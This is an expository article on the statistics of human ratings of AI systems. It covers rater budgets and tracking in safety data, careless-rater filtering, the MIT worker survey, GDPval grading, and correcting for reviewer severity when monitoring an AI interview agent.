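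The case for many ratings is weaker than the table of budgets suggests. In the same simulation, total variation favoured A in 86 percent of runs with one rating per comment, 77 percent with ten and 87 percent with 250, so one rating did about as well as 250. Pandita and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals (ranges of plausible values) for the difference between the models. On simulated DICES data, the interval for total variation was narrowest with seven ratings per item.

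A budget of 500 ratings, at 80 per item, covers only six conversations. That is enough in the simulator because B is worse than A on almost every item. A real safety model might do better than its rival on medical questions and worse on racist jokes, and six conversations would be too few to show that. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested their recommendations by collecting new ratings.

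### Keeping track of who rated what

Both simulations also treat ratings of different items as independent, as if each person had rated only one item. Homan and colleagues list this as a limitation. In May 2026 the same four researchers dropped the assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*.

They replaced the invented ratings with real ones, using a method called the bootstrap. It imitates a new evaluation by drawing at random from an existing dataset and putting each draw back, so the same item or rater can come up more than once. The researchers did this in three ways:

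- Tracked raters: draw the items, then draw one group of K raters and use that group's ratings of every item.
- Untracked raters: draw the items, then draw K raters separately for each item.
- Batches: draw batches of items, then items within each batch, and draw K raters for the whole batch.

If the draw includes someone who calls nearly everything unsafe, that person affects every conversation in the evaluation when raters are tracked. With untracked raters, the same person rates only some of the conversations, so the effect mostly averages out.

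Model A's responses come from a new draw of raters for the same items. Model B's come from another draw, with 30 percent of the responses changed at random. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result in each case.

| Data and measure | Raters | Budget | Ratings per item | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | Untracked | 5,000 | 40 | 0.019 |
| DICES, accuracy | Tracked | 5,000 | 40 | 0.045 |
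| DICES, mean absolute error | Untracked | 1,000 | 40 | 0.020 |
| DICES, mean absolute error | Tracked | 1,000 | 100 | 0.032 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | Untracked | 500 | 1 | 0.035 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | Batches of 20 | 2,500 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | Untracked | 500 | 9 | 0.011 |
| Toxicity, mean absolute error | Batches of 20 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.034 |

Accounting for which rater gave each rating weakened the evidence in every case. The effect was larger when only 20 percent of B's responses were changed. Accuracy on DICES then needed 25,000 ratings if raters were not tracked, and even 50,000 were not enough if they were.

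The researchers present the untracked results as too optimistic, which is true for a dataset like DICES. These results can also be read as a test of spreading items across raters. Both accuracy results for DICES use 40 ratings on each of 125 conversations. In the tracked version the same 40 people rate every conversation, while in the untracked version each conversation has its own random 40 raters from the pool of 123. The untracked version uses more people and gives a clearer result from the same number of ratings.

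This probably overstates the benefit for evaluations in which the same raters judge both systems. The simulation draws separate raters for the human ratings and for each model, so differences in how severe the raters are don't cancel as they would if the raters were shared.

The toxicity result fits the variance formula for repeated raters. If one person rates each batch, the 2,500 ratings come from 125 people, while the 500 untracked ratings come from up to 500 people. The batched evaluation needs more ratings but fewer people, so it could be cheaper if recruiting and training raters are the main expense.

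The fivefold increase is approximate. The researchers tested only budgets of 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. Since the p-value at 2,500 was 0.009, a smaller budget might have been enough.

The new results also undermine the rule that accuracy needs more items rather than more raters. For accuracy on DICES, the best number of ratings per item was 1 in *Forest vs Tree* but 40 here, even with untracked raters. For D3code, it rose from 2 to 100. Tracking can't explain these changes, so they must come from differences in how the two simulations generate ratings and errors.

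For toxicity, the best number of raters per item for accuracy stayed at one, but each comment has only five real ratings to draw from. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters, its p-values followed much the same pattern as those for toxicity. Five ratings per item may be too few to show whether more would help.

### One rating for translations, many for safety

A translation contest estimates the order of the systems from their average scores. If each rating comes from a new rater, the variance of the gap between two averages is

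variance of the gap = (K × item variance + rating variance) / total number of ratings per system

Here the item variance measures how much the true gap between the systems varies across items, and the rating variance measures how much raters' judgments of that gap differ on the same item. Suppose the item variance is 1, the rating variance is 4, and the evaluator collects 1,000 ratings of each system. The standard error of the gap is then 0.07 with one rating per item and 0.12 with ten.

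Raising K always increases the variance, even with noisy raters, because the evaluation covers fewer items. The increase was large in the translation data, where the systems' relative quality varied between documents. It was small in the simulations with 80 or more ratings per item, where B was worse on almost every item.

The formula doesn't apply to measures such as total variation, which need a good estimate of opinion on each item, or when the evaluator wants to know about particular items. The second exception also holds for translation. Riley and colleagues mention earlier work in which a single segment needed at least 15 ratings from crowd workers for a reliable score. They also warn that their advice is based on ratings by experienced professionals and may suit other raters less well.

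A company choosing between two chatbots by the share of replies that people call unsafe should usually collect one rating per reply, from many raters across many conversations, and have the same rater judge both chatbots' replies to a prompt. If the company wants to find the replies that offend a sizeable minority, it needs dozens of ratings for each reply. It could do both by collecting single ratings on a large set of conversations and dozens of ratings per reply on a small one.

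### Disagreement as information

Measuring how raters split on an item makes sense only if the split reflects real differences in their views. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as signal when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and as noise when it comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions and hides a correct label.

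Aroyo and colleagues put safety largely in the second group. They describe differences between raters as diversity, and avoid the word bias because it suggests something to remove. A majority vote would record a reply as safe even if 45 percent of people found it unsafe. Some evidence suggests that error is a minor part of disagreement elsewhere too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between AI answers. Raters disagreed on more than 30 percent of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements purely to error.

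In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues looked for the reasons behind individual DICES ratings. They fitted a small set of rules to each rater's judgments, using features such as "the chatbot changes the subject", and compared these with rules fitted to safety experts' judgments. Some raters objected when the chatbot deflected a harmful remark without rejecting it, or asked a friendly follow-up question. The experts had called these replies safe, but the instructions did not settle whether they were, and the objection is reasonable.

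Other raters misunderstood the task, which was to judge the chatbot's reply. They called a reply unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded well. A rater who does this will be consistent across conversations, so stable disagreement doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in values. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding, but adding raters who share it would not.

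Oesterling and colleagues also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it. This is only one of 350 conversations, and the researchers warn against using such patterns to predict an individual's opinion.

Having more than a hundred raters did not bring the crowd closer to the experts. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34 percent of the conversations, and in most of these cases (30 percent of all conversations) the expert chose unsafe and the crowd chose safe. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for such a one-sided difference. Either the crowd tended to miss the same problems or the experts applied a stricter standard than most people want, and the ratings alone don't show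 which.

### Careless raters also disagree

Inattentive raters also produce disagreement. The DICES scoring rule makes this worse, because one "yes" among 16 answers makes the whole rating unsafe. If a rater clicked "yes" by mistake on just 2 percent of questions, and the slips were independent, that rater would rate 28 percent of completely harmless replies unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues call for more work on separating sincere beliefs from rater error and poor task design.

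They removed the 19 raters after collecting the ratings, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. *Forest vs Tree* and the 2026 follow-up both describe DICES as having 123 raters, so they seem to include these 19. A rater who gives every conversation the same label looks extremely severe or lenient, and could account for part of the gap between tracked and untracked results.

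Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested the effect of removing the raters who disagree most with the others. They used DICES and a survey of crowd workers, with three common ways of scoring a rater's reliability. In DICES, they treated the 19 raters who had already been removed as the careless ones to find. The methods worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent of raters, although those 19 made up 15 percent of the DICES raters. Beyond about 5 percent, the methods increasingly removed honest dissenters, and the average ratings moved away from those of the careful raters.

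Most careless raters were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else. The ones who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers were less random than those of honest raters. On a dataset where most ratings are "safe", someone who always clicks "safe" will often agree with the others, so a filter based on agreement will keep that person. For DICES, the finding about repeated answers is partly circular, since giving identical answers was one of the reasons for removing raters.

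Repetitive answers aren't proof of carelessness either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts rated AI responses about mental health on a five-point scale. One gave 92 percent of the responses a 2 for boundaries, while another used 3, 4 and 5. The strict expert's written comments stressed cultural context and therapeutic engagement, which suggests a demanding standard. A filter for repetitive answers could easily have removed this expert.

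*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposes a statistical model that uses raters' backgrounds to keep disagreements between groups while removing careless ratings. The model recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods, but the test used artificial data, where the researchers knew which disagreements were genuine. Such a model would presumably still treat ratings as careless if they came from a person whose views are unusual within their own group.

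Fleisig and colleagues recommend judging raters by evidence that doesn't depend on agreement, such as the time they spend and their answers to questions with one clear answer. An evaluator could include a few replies that are plainly harmless or plainly dangerous and remove only the raters who get those wrong. Disagreements about the other replies would stay in the data.

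## A survey in which workers rate AI answers to tasks from their own jobs

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The survey collected 60,845 ratings of AI answers to work tasks from people whose jobs include those tasks. Each person may have supplied only five ratings, whereas every rater in the chatbot safety data judged all 350 conversations.

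### From a job description to a score

The tasks come from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes what people do in each occupation. The survey works like this:

1. GPT-4 picks out the tasks on which a language model could save a worker at least 10 percent of the time.
2. GPT-5 writes six specific versions of each task, called instances.
3. Five models from a pool of 41 answer each instance in up to 700 words.
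4. A worker from the occupation chooses a task, confirms that the instance is realistic and representative, and rates all five answers. The survey doesn't mention that AI wrote them.
5. Collection stops at two instances per task, each with its own set of five ratings.

Workers rate each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view it. A score of 1 to 3 means that someone would have to redo most of the work, and 4 to 6 means that the answer needs edits. A 7 means that the answer is just good enough to use as it is, an 8 means that it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means that it is better than that. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success.

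In one task, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three bills by hand. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each should show $3 for it. One AI answer put $6 on each. The worker who rated the answer noticed the mistake, but the survey relies on a single person to notice it.

Mertens and colleagues published early results in March 2026 and a much larger version in July. Each slope in the table is the change in the log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) when a task takes ten times as long.

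| | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Answers scoring 7 or more | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| Collected data excluded | 34.6 percent | 43.0 percent |
| Slope, all ratings | −0.311 | −0.269 |
| Slope, answers in fixed order | −0.340 | −0.361 |
| Slope, answers in random order | −0.223 | −0.243 |
| Slope, personal care and service jobs | −0.93 | −0.39 |

The July slope means that the success rate falls by only about 6.6 percentage points when a task is ten times as long. An earlier study of software and research tasks by the evaluator METR found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. With a shallower slope, progress raises success on short and long tasks together rather than suddenly on a narrow band of tasks. By the July estimates, the best models succeeded on about 60 percent of 90-minute tasks in mid-2024 and on more than 70 percent by the third quarter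 of 2025.

### How much the choice of workers matters

Mertens and colleagues publish no measure of agreement between workers and no estimate of how much workers differ in leniency or capability. The number of workers is also uncertain. A note to one figure mentions 12,078 participants, but this is also the number of instances, so it may be a count of completed surveys. If nobody took the survey twice, each person supplied about 0.008 percent of the ratings, compared with 3.8 percent for the busiest rater at WMT.

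The formula for raters of unequal skill can substitute for the missing check. Let p be the average acceptance rate, 0.6, and let s be the standard deviation that workers' acceptance rates would have if they all saw comparable answers. If s is 0.2, a fairly strict worker would accept 40 percent of answers and a fairly lenient one 80 percent. The table gives the standard error of the overall success rate, in percentage points.

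| Ratings per worker | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | Each worker accepts everything or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (about 12,000 workers) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| 50 (about 1,200 workers) | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 6,085 (ten workers) | 3.2 | 6.3 | 15.5 |

If each worker gave five ratings, even the implausible case in the last column leaves an error of less than half a point. Differences between workers would matter to the overall rate only if far fewer than 12,000 workers took part. This calculation covers only the chance variation in which workers took part, not whether the average worker has the right standard.

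### Why the errors are clustered by worker

A worker's five ratings are not independent. A lenient person raises all five, and so does an easy task. Mertens and colleagues therefore cluster their standard errors by participant, which means adding up each person's deviations before squaring them. For a simple average, the calculation is

variance of the average = sum over workers of (sum of the worker's deviations)² / N²

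where N is the number of ratings. Suppose a worker accepts all five answers when the average acceptance rate is 60 percent. Each rating is 0.4 above average. If the five were independent, they would add 5 × 0.4², or 0.8, to the sum. Clustering adds (5 × 0.4)², or 4, because the five ratings may all reflect one person's leniency.

This matters a good deal for the slope because all five answers share one task duration. If the logarithms of the durations roughly follow a bell curve, 60,845 independent ratings would give the slope a standard error of about 0.012, compared with the clustered standard error of 0.017. The difference implies a design effect of about 1.9. With five ratings per worker, that means a correlation of about 0.2 between any two accept-or-reject decisions by the same worker. The March figures give nearly the same correlation.

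Leniency could explain all of that correlation or hardly any of it. Only one worker rated each instance, so nobody can tell whether high ratings come from a lenient worker or an easy task. If leniency explained all of the correlation, s would be about 0.22, close to the middle column of the table.

Clustering by worker makes the margin of error more accurate but doesn't change the estimate. It also treats different workers as independent, although two nurses may well share a professional standard that two waiters don't.

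### What the spreading protects

Comparisons between models benefit most from spreading ratings across many workers. If the 41 models had equal shares, each would have about 1,480 ratings from about as many workers. With one rating per worker, differences in leniency add no extra variance, and the standard error of the gap between two models is about 1.8 percentage points. The design is less fully crossed than one in which each rater judges every system, because any two models appear together in only about a tenth of each one's sets, but this hardly matters with so many workers.

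The measured improvement over time is also fairly reliable. Workers rated old and new models during the same ten months, so a change in who was rating can't be mistaken for progress. General leniency wouldn't create the trend either. Raising the bar for success from 7 to 8 lowers the projected success rate for 2030 only from 88–97 percent to 85–96 percent, assuming that progress continues at the recent pace. Shared tastes are a bigger problem. If most workers overvalue neat formatting and newer models format their answers better, some of the measured progress is only in formatting.

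### What it leaves exposed

A single task's score is nearly useless. It comes from at most two workers, who usually rate ten answers between them. With an s of 0.2, its standard error is 20 percentage points, and the score also depends on whether the task happened to get answers from GPT-5 or from a small model such as Gemma 3 1B.

The slopes for whole groups of occupations can be unstable too. In the March version, personal care and service had by far the steepest slope of any sizeable group, based on 485 ratings (97 sets of five), and Mertens and colleagues called it a notable exception to the general pattern. By the July version, the group had 1,770 ratings and its slope had shrunk from −0.93 to −0.39, not much steeper than the −0.34 for architecture and engineering. The slope for protective service jobs changed sign between the two versions.

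More ratings won't settle comparisons between occupations, because workers rate only answers to tasks from their own line of work. In July, 49.8 percent of answers to legal tasks were successes, against 69.0 percent in installation, maintenance and repair. AI may be worse at legal tasks, or lawyers may rate more strictly. The same problem affects the slope of success against task length if stricter occupations also have longer tasks. Mertens and colleagues also estimated the slope by comparing workers only with others in the same occupation, which removes differences between occupations in both rating standards and actual task difficulty. The slope became shallower, at −0.17, so differences in strictness between occupations were not masking a steeper slope.

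The absolute success rate is the figure most vulnerable to lenient raters. If workers score every answer one point higher than a real manager would, only the answers they gave an 8 or 9 deserve at least a 7, and the true success rate is 49.7 percent instead of 60. If they score two points higher, only the answers they gave a 9 qualify, and the rate is 27 percent. Both rates come directly from the shares of answers that received those scores, with no further assumptions about the data. Workers judged more than a quarter of the answers to be better than an average worker's, which seems generous given that the pool included models as old as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. But many of the tasks call for short, routine writing that even older models do well.

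Leniency distorts statements about task length even more. When the slope is shallow, a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in duration. In the March version, the best models of mid-2024 had a 50 percent success rate on tasks of about three hours. With 8 as the bar for success, that duration fell to nine minutes. Partly for this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by changes in the success rate, which is probably the better measure for readers to use too.

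### What the checks can show

Participants needed at least six months' experience in the occupation, which ruled out 21 percent of those who tried to take the March survey and 13.7 percent in July. They also needed an approval rating of 75 percent on Prolific, the platform that supplied them. These rules give some assurance that workers know the job, but they don't check whether someone can find a mistake in another person's work, which the qualification tests described earlier are meant to do.

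The researchers could directly verify the experience of some participants in some occupations. They found no meaningful difference between these participants' responses and everyone else's, which eases the concern that some people lied about their experience. The comparison provides little evidence about how well participants judge AI answers, because two groups can have the same average even if one has a much wider mix of good and bad judges. It also would not detect leniency that verified workers share with the rest.

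The exclusions are heavier than in most of the evaluations discussed so far. The researchers dropped and replaced people who failed more than one of four attention checks, gave nearly the same score to every answer, reported implausible task times, rushed, or contradicted themselves. This must have removed many careless workers, though it may also have removed some who thought all five answers were equally good. Dropping people with repetitive scores also lowers the correlation within workers, so the 0.2 estimated above is probably too low for the original pool. Mertens and colleagues don't report how often the excluded workers accepted answers, so the effect of the exclusions on the 60 percent figure is unknown.

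The July appendix comes closest to a test of capability, splitting the remaining workers by their results on attention checks. About 41 percent of the ratings came from people who had failed a check.

| | Failed no checks | Failed one check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 36,165 | 24,680 |
| Slope with task duration | −0.267 | −0.272 |
| Yearly improvement in log-odds | 0.414 | 0.336 |

The less attentive workers recorded only about four fifths as much improvement from older to newer models as the more attentive workers did, a difference of about three standard errors. This matches the arithmetic for less skilled raters, so capability does vary in this group and affects a headline result. The effect is modest, since the more attentive workers' trend is only 8 percent steeper than the trend for everyone (0.382). However, an attention check is a crude measure of capability, because someone can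 read every word and still not know the tax rules.

Older workers may also have been slightly more lenient. With other characteristics held constant, the log-odds of acceptance rose by 0.006 with each year of age, so a worker 30 years older than another would have an acceptance rate about 4 percentage points higher. But that analysis doesn't adjust for occupation, so the difference could arise because older workers rated easier tasks.

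The last check compares ratings from before and after 4 February 2026, when the survey switched from showing the answers in a fixed order to a random one. In March, the difference between the slopes for the two periods, −0.340 and −0.223, was within the range of chance. With July's larger sample, the difference was nearly the same size but about three standard errors, so chance is no longer a good explanation. The change in order may not be the cause, because the later ratings also came from different people doing different tasks. Whatever the cause, both slopes are far shallower than METR's.

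Order effects are a bigger concern when comparing models. The five answers in a set share the same task duration, but a fixed order could regularly put one model in the favourable position. The published comparison covers only the duration slope. Fixed-order ratings fell from 75 percent of the data in March to 21 percent in July, so any such advantage should now be smaller. None of this shows how capable the workers are.

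### Mistakes that are harder to see in long tasks

Low rater skill could also make the slope of success rate against task duration look too shallow. Suppose workers accept 90 percent of good answers and 30 percent of bad ones. Any true difference in success rates would then shrink to 60 percent of its size (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6), so a true drop of 11 points per tenfold increase in duration would look like the 6.6 points in the survey. Mertens and colleagues write that noise in judging the outputs is unlikely to bias their estimates materially, but random errors in a yes-or-no outcome push a slope towards zero.

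Errors of this kind are unlikely to explain the whole difference from METR. They would have to shrink the slope to a quarter of its size, which would happen if workers accepted, say, 70 percent of good answers and 45 percent of bad ones. Ratings from workers who did worse on the attention checks also gave the same slope as the other workers' ratings, which is further evidence against this explanation.

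It would be worse if workers missed more mistakes in longer tasks, and this seems quite likely. A wrong restaurant bill is easy to check. One of the week-long tasks asks for a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturing firm, with a budget of $150,000, and a bad plan can read very well. Here is an invented case in which workers always accept 90 percent of good answers:

| | Short task | Long task |
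|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really good | 70 percent | 40 percent |
| Bad answers that workers accept | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Answers that workers accept | 69 percent | 60 percent |

A true drop of 30 points appears as a drop of 9. Mertens and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the workers' estimates of task duration, and found that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to hide a slope like METR's. They report no similar test for errors in the ratings. The shallow slope is still the best estimate from these data, but it assumes that workers judge long tasks about as well as short ones.

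### Three experts for each answer

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar question with more depth and less breadth. Professionals compared AI work with work by a human expert. The main results cover 220 tasks, five from each of 44 occupations. The professionals recruited for the project had at least four years' experience in the occupation, with an average of 14, and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz.

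Graders saw the request and any reference files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 test, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 percent of its comparisons.

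GDPval's graders compare AI work with human work, so a grader's general leniency cancels out. The human work also gives them a fixed standard, whereas the MIT workers had to imagine an average colleague. The two success rates still aren't comparable, because GDPval's human competitors were experienced professionals and many of its tasks required spreadsheets, slides or other files.

Using several graders also lets Patwardhan and colleagues measure agreement. They score a comparison 1 if the model wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human wins, then calculate

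agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

averaged over pairs of graders. The result was 70.8 percent, which is less impressive than it sounds. Under this formula, two graders who choose independently from the same mix of scores agree at least 50 percent of the time, so agreement corrected for chance, as in Cohen's kappa, is at most about 0.42. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that their work is easier to tell from an expert's, but chance agreement also rises when nearly every comparison has the same winner.

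The agreement rate of 70.8 percent gives a rough idea of how skilled the experts were. If we ignore ties and assume that one piece of work is always better and that graders err independently, each with the same probability p of picking the better one, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. Then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708, so p is about 0.82. The observed lead of one side over the other would be the true lead multiplied by 2p − 1, or about 64 percent of it. If graders share mistakes, the real p is lower. In a separate exercise, other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses to the human, and 23 percent of their ratings favoured GPT-5.

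Grading of this kind is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that an expert's first review of a task takes 109 minutes and costs about $86 at median wages. At that price, reviewing each of the MIT survey's 12,078 instances once would cost about a million dollars. The survey's thousands of tasks are probably more useful for comparing models across the whole economy than repeated grading of a few hundred, because five tasks give little basis for judging an occupation, even when experts grade them carefully.

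The survey could still add a small overlap between raters by having a second worker rate the same five answers for 300 randomly chosen instances. This would increase the number of ratings by only 2.5 percent. The correlation between the two workers' ratings would show how much of the 0.2 comes from the task, and the remainder would give a first estimate of how much workers differ in leniency. Someone would have to regrade a sample of short and long answers as slowly as the GDPval experts did to find out whether workers are lenient as a group or miss more in long tasks.

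## An AI job interviewer scored by three reviewers: when a new rater looks like a worse product

The MIT survey spread its ratings over thousands of workers, so no single worker could move the overall result. A company that checks its own product every two weeks usually relies on a few people, and the group changes over time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a case in which one new reviewer's harsher scores hid most of a product's improvement.

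Zara is an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video. It belongs to micro1, a firm that recruits people for AI training and other remote work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) evaluates Zara using micro1's data, and the firm's web page for the paper lists Esposito as its chief economist. He therefore has an interest in the finding that Zara improved more than the raw scores suggest, although the paper gives enough numbers for readers to check the main steps.

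### The recordings and the reviewers

Between March and August 2026, reviewers at micro1 watched 2,611 recordings of real interviews and scored each on nine categories: conversation structure, handling of interruptions, latency (how long the agent takes to respond), speech pacing, coherence, synchronization of sound and picture, freezes, audio quality and the outcome of the interview. Each score is the share of checks in that category that the agent passed. The main index is the average of the nine scores, expressed in standard deviations. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as lost data or a dropped call.

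The recordings form 14 batches, about one every two weeks. Reviewer A worked on every batch, alone for the first five. Reviewer B joined for the batch of 21 May and scored about half of each batch from then on. Reviewer C scored 47 recordings, all in the 21 May batch. Reviewer A supplied 61 percent of all the scores and Reviewer B 37 percent, so the effective number of raters was about two.

### How a new reviewer moves the average

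The average score of a batch depends on the agent and on who did the scoring:

batch average = agent's quality + sum over reviewers of (share of the batch × reviewer effect) + noise

A reviewer effect is negative for a severe reviewer and positive for a lenient one. Subtracting one batch's average from a later one's gives

change in average = change in agent's quality + sum over reviewers of (change in share × reviewer effect) + change in noise

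Reviewer B scored 0.79 standard deviations below Reviewer A on the same batches. If Reviewer B takes over half of Reviewer A's recordings, the average falls by about 0.4 standard deviations even if the agent hasn't changed. Scoring more recordings wouldn't shrink the fall and would make it look more convincing. In a batch of 260 recordings, ordinary variation between interviews gives a standard error of only about 0.06, so a drop of 0.4 would look too large to be chance.

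Between 9 May and 10 August, Reviewer B's share rose from zero to 43 percent, which lowered the average by 0.34. The raw average still rose by 0.13, so the agent itself improved by about 0.48 (the figures don't add exactly because of rounding). Over the whole period, the raw index was flat, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. With the reviewer effects removed, the trend was 0.102 a month, and the smoothed index rose by 0.53 from the end of March to 10 August.

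Reviewer B, the newcomer, made the agent look better by flagging critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than Reviewer A in the same batches. In the raw data, critical failures fell by a statistically significant 1.16 points a month. After adjustment, the decline was 0.78 points a month, which could be due to chance. Someone reading the raw averages would have concluded that the agent was having fewer serious failures but not improving otherwise, when the adjusted data showed stronger evidence of improvement on the index.

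If 20 people had shared the work equally, one newcomer as severe as Reviewer B would have lowered the average by only 0.04. With two or three reviewers, the firm has to estimate each reviewer's effect on the scores and remove it.

### Estimating the reviewer effects

Zhang and Esposito use a regression with fixed effects, which gives each batch and each reviewer a number and finds the numbers that best fit the scores. A batch's number estimates what its average score would have been if Reviewer A had scored all of it. Zhang and Esposito then smooth these estimates over time because some batches are small and noisy.

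The batch a recording came from explained 1.4 percent of the variance in the index, and batch and reviewer together explained 16.2 percent. These figures describe single recordings. Averaging over a batch removes most of the variation between interviews, so differences between reviewers that explain about 15 percent of the variation between recordings could hide most of the change between batches.

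### Overlap between reviewers

The method works only because the reviewers overlapped. Reviewers A and B both scored recordings of the same agent from the 1 June batch, so the difference between their scores there estimates the difference in their severity. Reviewer A also scored the 9 May batch, so the change in Reviewer A's scores between the two batches estimates the change in the agent.

If Reviewer B had replaced Reviewer A on 21 May, the data would have contained neither comparison. An unchanged agent would have appeared to get 0.79 standard deviations worse overnight, and the firm would have had no statistical way to tell whether the agent or the reviewer was responsible.

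Reviewers don't all have to work on the same batch. If A shares a batch with B, and B shares a later one with D, the analyst can compare A with D through B. Economists use the same reasoning to separate workers' effects on wages from firms' effects. Workers who change employers link the firms, as reviewers who score several batches link the batches. *A Users’ Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) traces the standard model to work by Abowd, Kramarz and Margolis in 1999.

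When the links are missing, the data split into groups with no common scale. Jochmans and Weidner (2016), in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data*, show that each group then needs its own baseline, so an analyst can compare people only within a group. This problem can go unnoticed even in a large dataset. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyses 142,030 marks from a clinical examination for doctors in the United Kingdom. The full dataset was connected, so the researchers could compare all the examiners, but when they used only two consecutive sittings, the data split into 19 unconnected groups.

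Weak links are also a problem. In a loosely connected network of teachers in North Carolina, Jochmans and Weidner found that the usual standard errors for individual teachers were about 40 percent too small on average. At micro1, nine shared batches link Reviewers A and B, and the standard error of the gap between them is 0.05. Only one batch links Reviewer C to the others, and the standard error of that gap is 0.13.

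Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one rater on every batch and giving part of each batch to two raters. They apply this to AI judges too, writing that "a judge version is a rater". A firm that updates its AI judge can run the old and new versions on the same batch before switching, which costs much less than paying two people.

### Who gets the difficult interviews

Reviewers A and B scored different recordings from the same batches, so comparing them is fair only if neither tended to get harder interviews, such as those with candidates on poor internet connections. The recordings came with no information about the candidate's job, device or connection, so Zhang and Esposito could not check this directly.

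They offer an indirect check that uses only Reviewer A's scores. These rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly more than the adjusted index. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the estimate of Reviewer B's severity, but the check doesn't rule out uneven assignment. If the interviews were split evenly and Reviewer B's were 0.3 standard deviations worse than Reviewer A's, Reviewer A's would be 0.15 better than the batch as a whole. Reviewer A had scored everything until 21 May, so both Reviewer A's average and the adjusted index would rise by 0.15 when Reviewer B arrived, even if the agent stayed the same.

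There is some evidence that the two sets of recordings were similar. The reviewers gave similar scores for freezes, interruptions and synchronization, though Reviewer B's should have been lower if Reviewer B had received the calls with the worst technical problems. Reviewer B also flagged fewer critical failures. Assigning recordings at random, or having both reviewers score some of the same ones, would settle the question.

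### Whether severity stayed constant

The correction subtracts the same amount from Reviewer B's effect in every batch, so it also assumes that the gap between the reviewers didn't change. Zhang and Esposito tested this by calculating the gap separately for each of the nine batches that both reviewers scored.

| Batch | Reviewer B's share | Index, B minus A (standard deviations) | Critical failures, B minus A (percentage points) |
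|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 38% | −0.66 | −7.2 |
| 1 June | 51% | −0.53 | −5.5 |
| 9 June | 46% | −0.76 | −0.6 |
| 17 June | 45% | −0.89 | −6.1 |
| 29 June | 51% | −0.90 | −2.1 |
| 13 July | 52% | −0.89 | +0.5 |
| 27 July | 56% | −0.89 | −0.6 |
| 10 August | 43% | −0.68 | +0.4 |
| 24 August (35 recordings) | 37% | −0.74 | 0.0 |

Reviewer B was harsher on the index in every batch, but not by the same amount. To see whether chance could explain the variation, Zhang and Esposito took the distance of each batch's gap from the pooled gap, squared it, divided it by the variance of that batch's gap and added up the results. A constant gap would give a total of about 8. The total was 19.0 (p = 0.015), so the gap did change.

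This makes little difference to the trend over several months. Between 9 May and 10 August, Reviewer A's own average rose by about 0.42, compared with 0.48 under the constant correction. It matters more for single batches. On 1 June, Reviewer B's scores were closer to Reviewer A's than usual, so the constant correction put the agent about 0.13 above Reviewer A's own average for that batch, a quarter of the improvement over the whole period. Zhang and Esposito also place the largest single jump in the adjusted index at this batch, so the jump may look somewhat sharper than it was.

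The gap on critical failures was large in three of the first four shared batches and close to zero from July. It may have shrunk because critical failures became rarer over the summer, rather than because Reviewer B became stricter. Two reviewers can't differ by 7 points when hardly any interviews fail, so a constant difference in percentage points is a poor description of severity for rare events.

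The gaps also can't show whose standards moved. If Reviewers A and B had both become more lenient at the same rate, the gap between them would have stayed the same and the agent would have seemed to improve. A shared drift of only 0.1 standard deviations a month would account for the whole adjusted trend. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* describes a latent-trait model, a type covered in the next section, that lets each rater's severity change over time. But if all raters drift together, a model needs a fixed point of comparison to detect it.

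The firm's old recordings don't change, so reviewers could score some of the March recordings again in August, mixed in with new ones and without dates. If the old recordings got higher scores the second time, the reviewers had become more lenient. The firm spent roughly $13 in reviewer pay per recording, so scoring 100 of them again would cost about $1,300.

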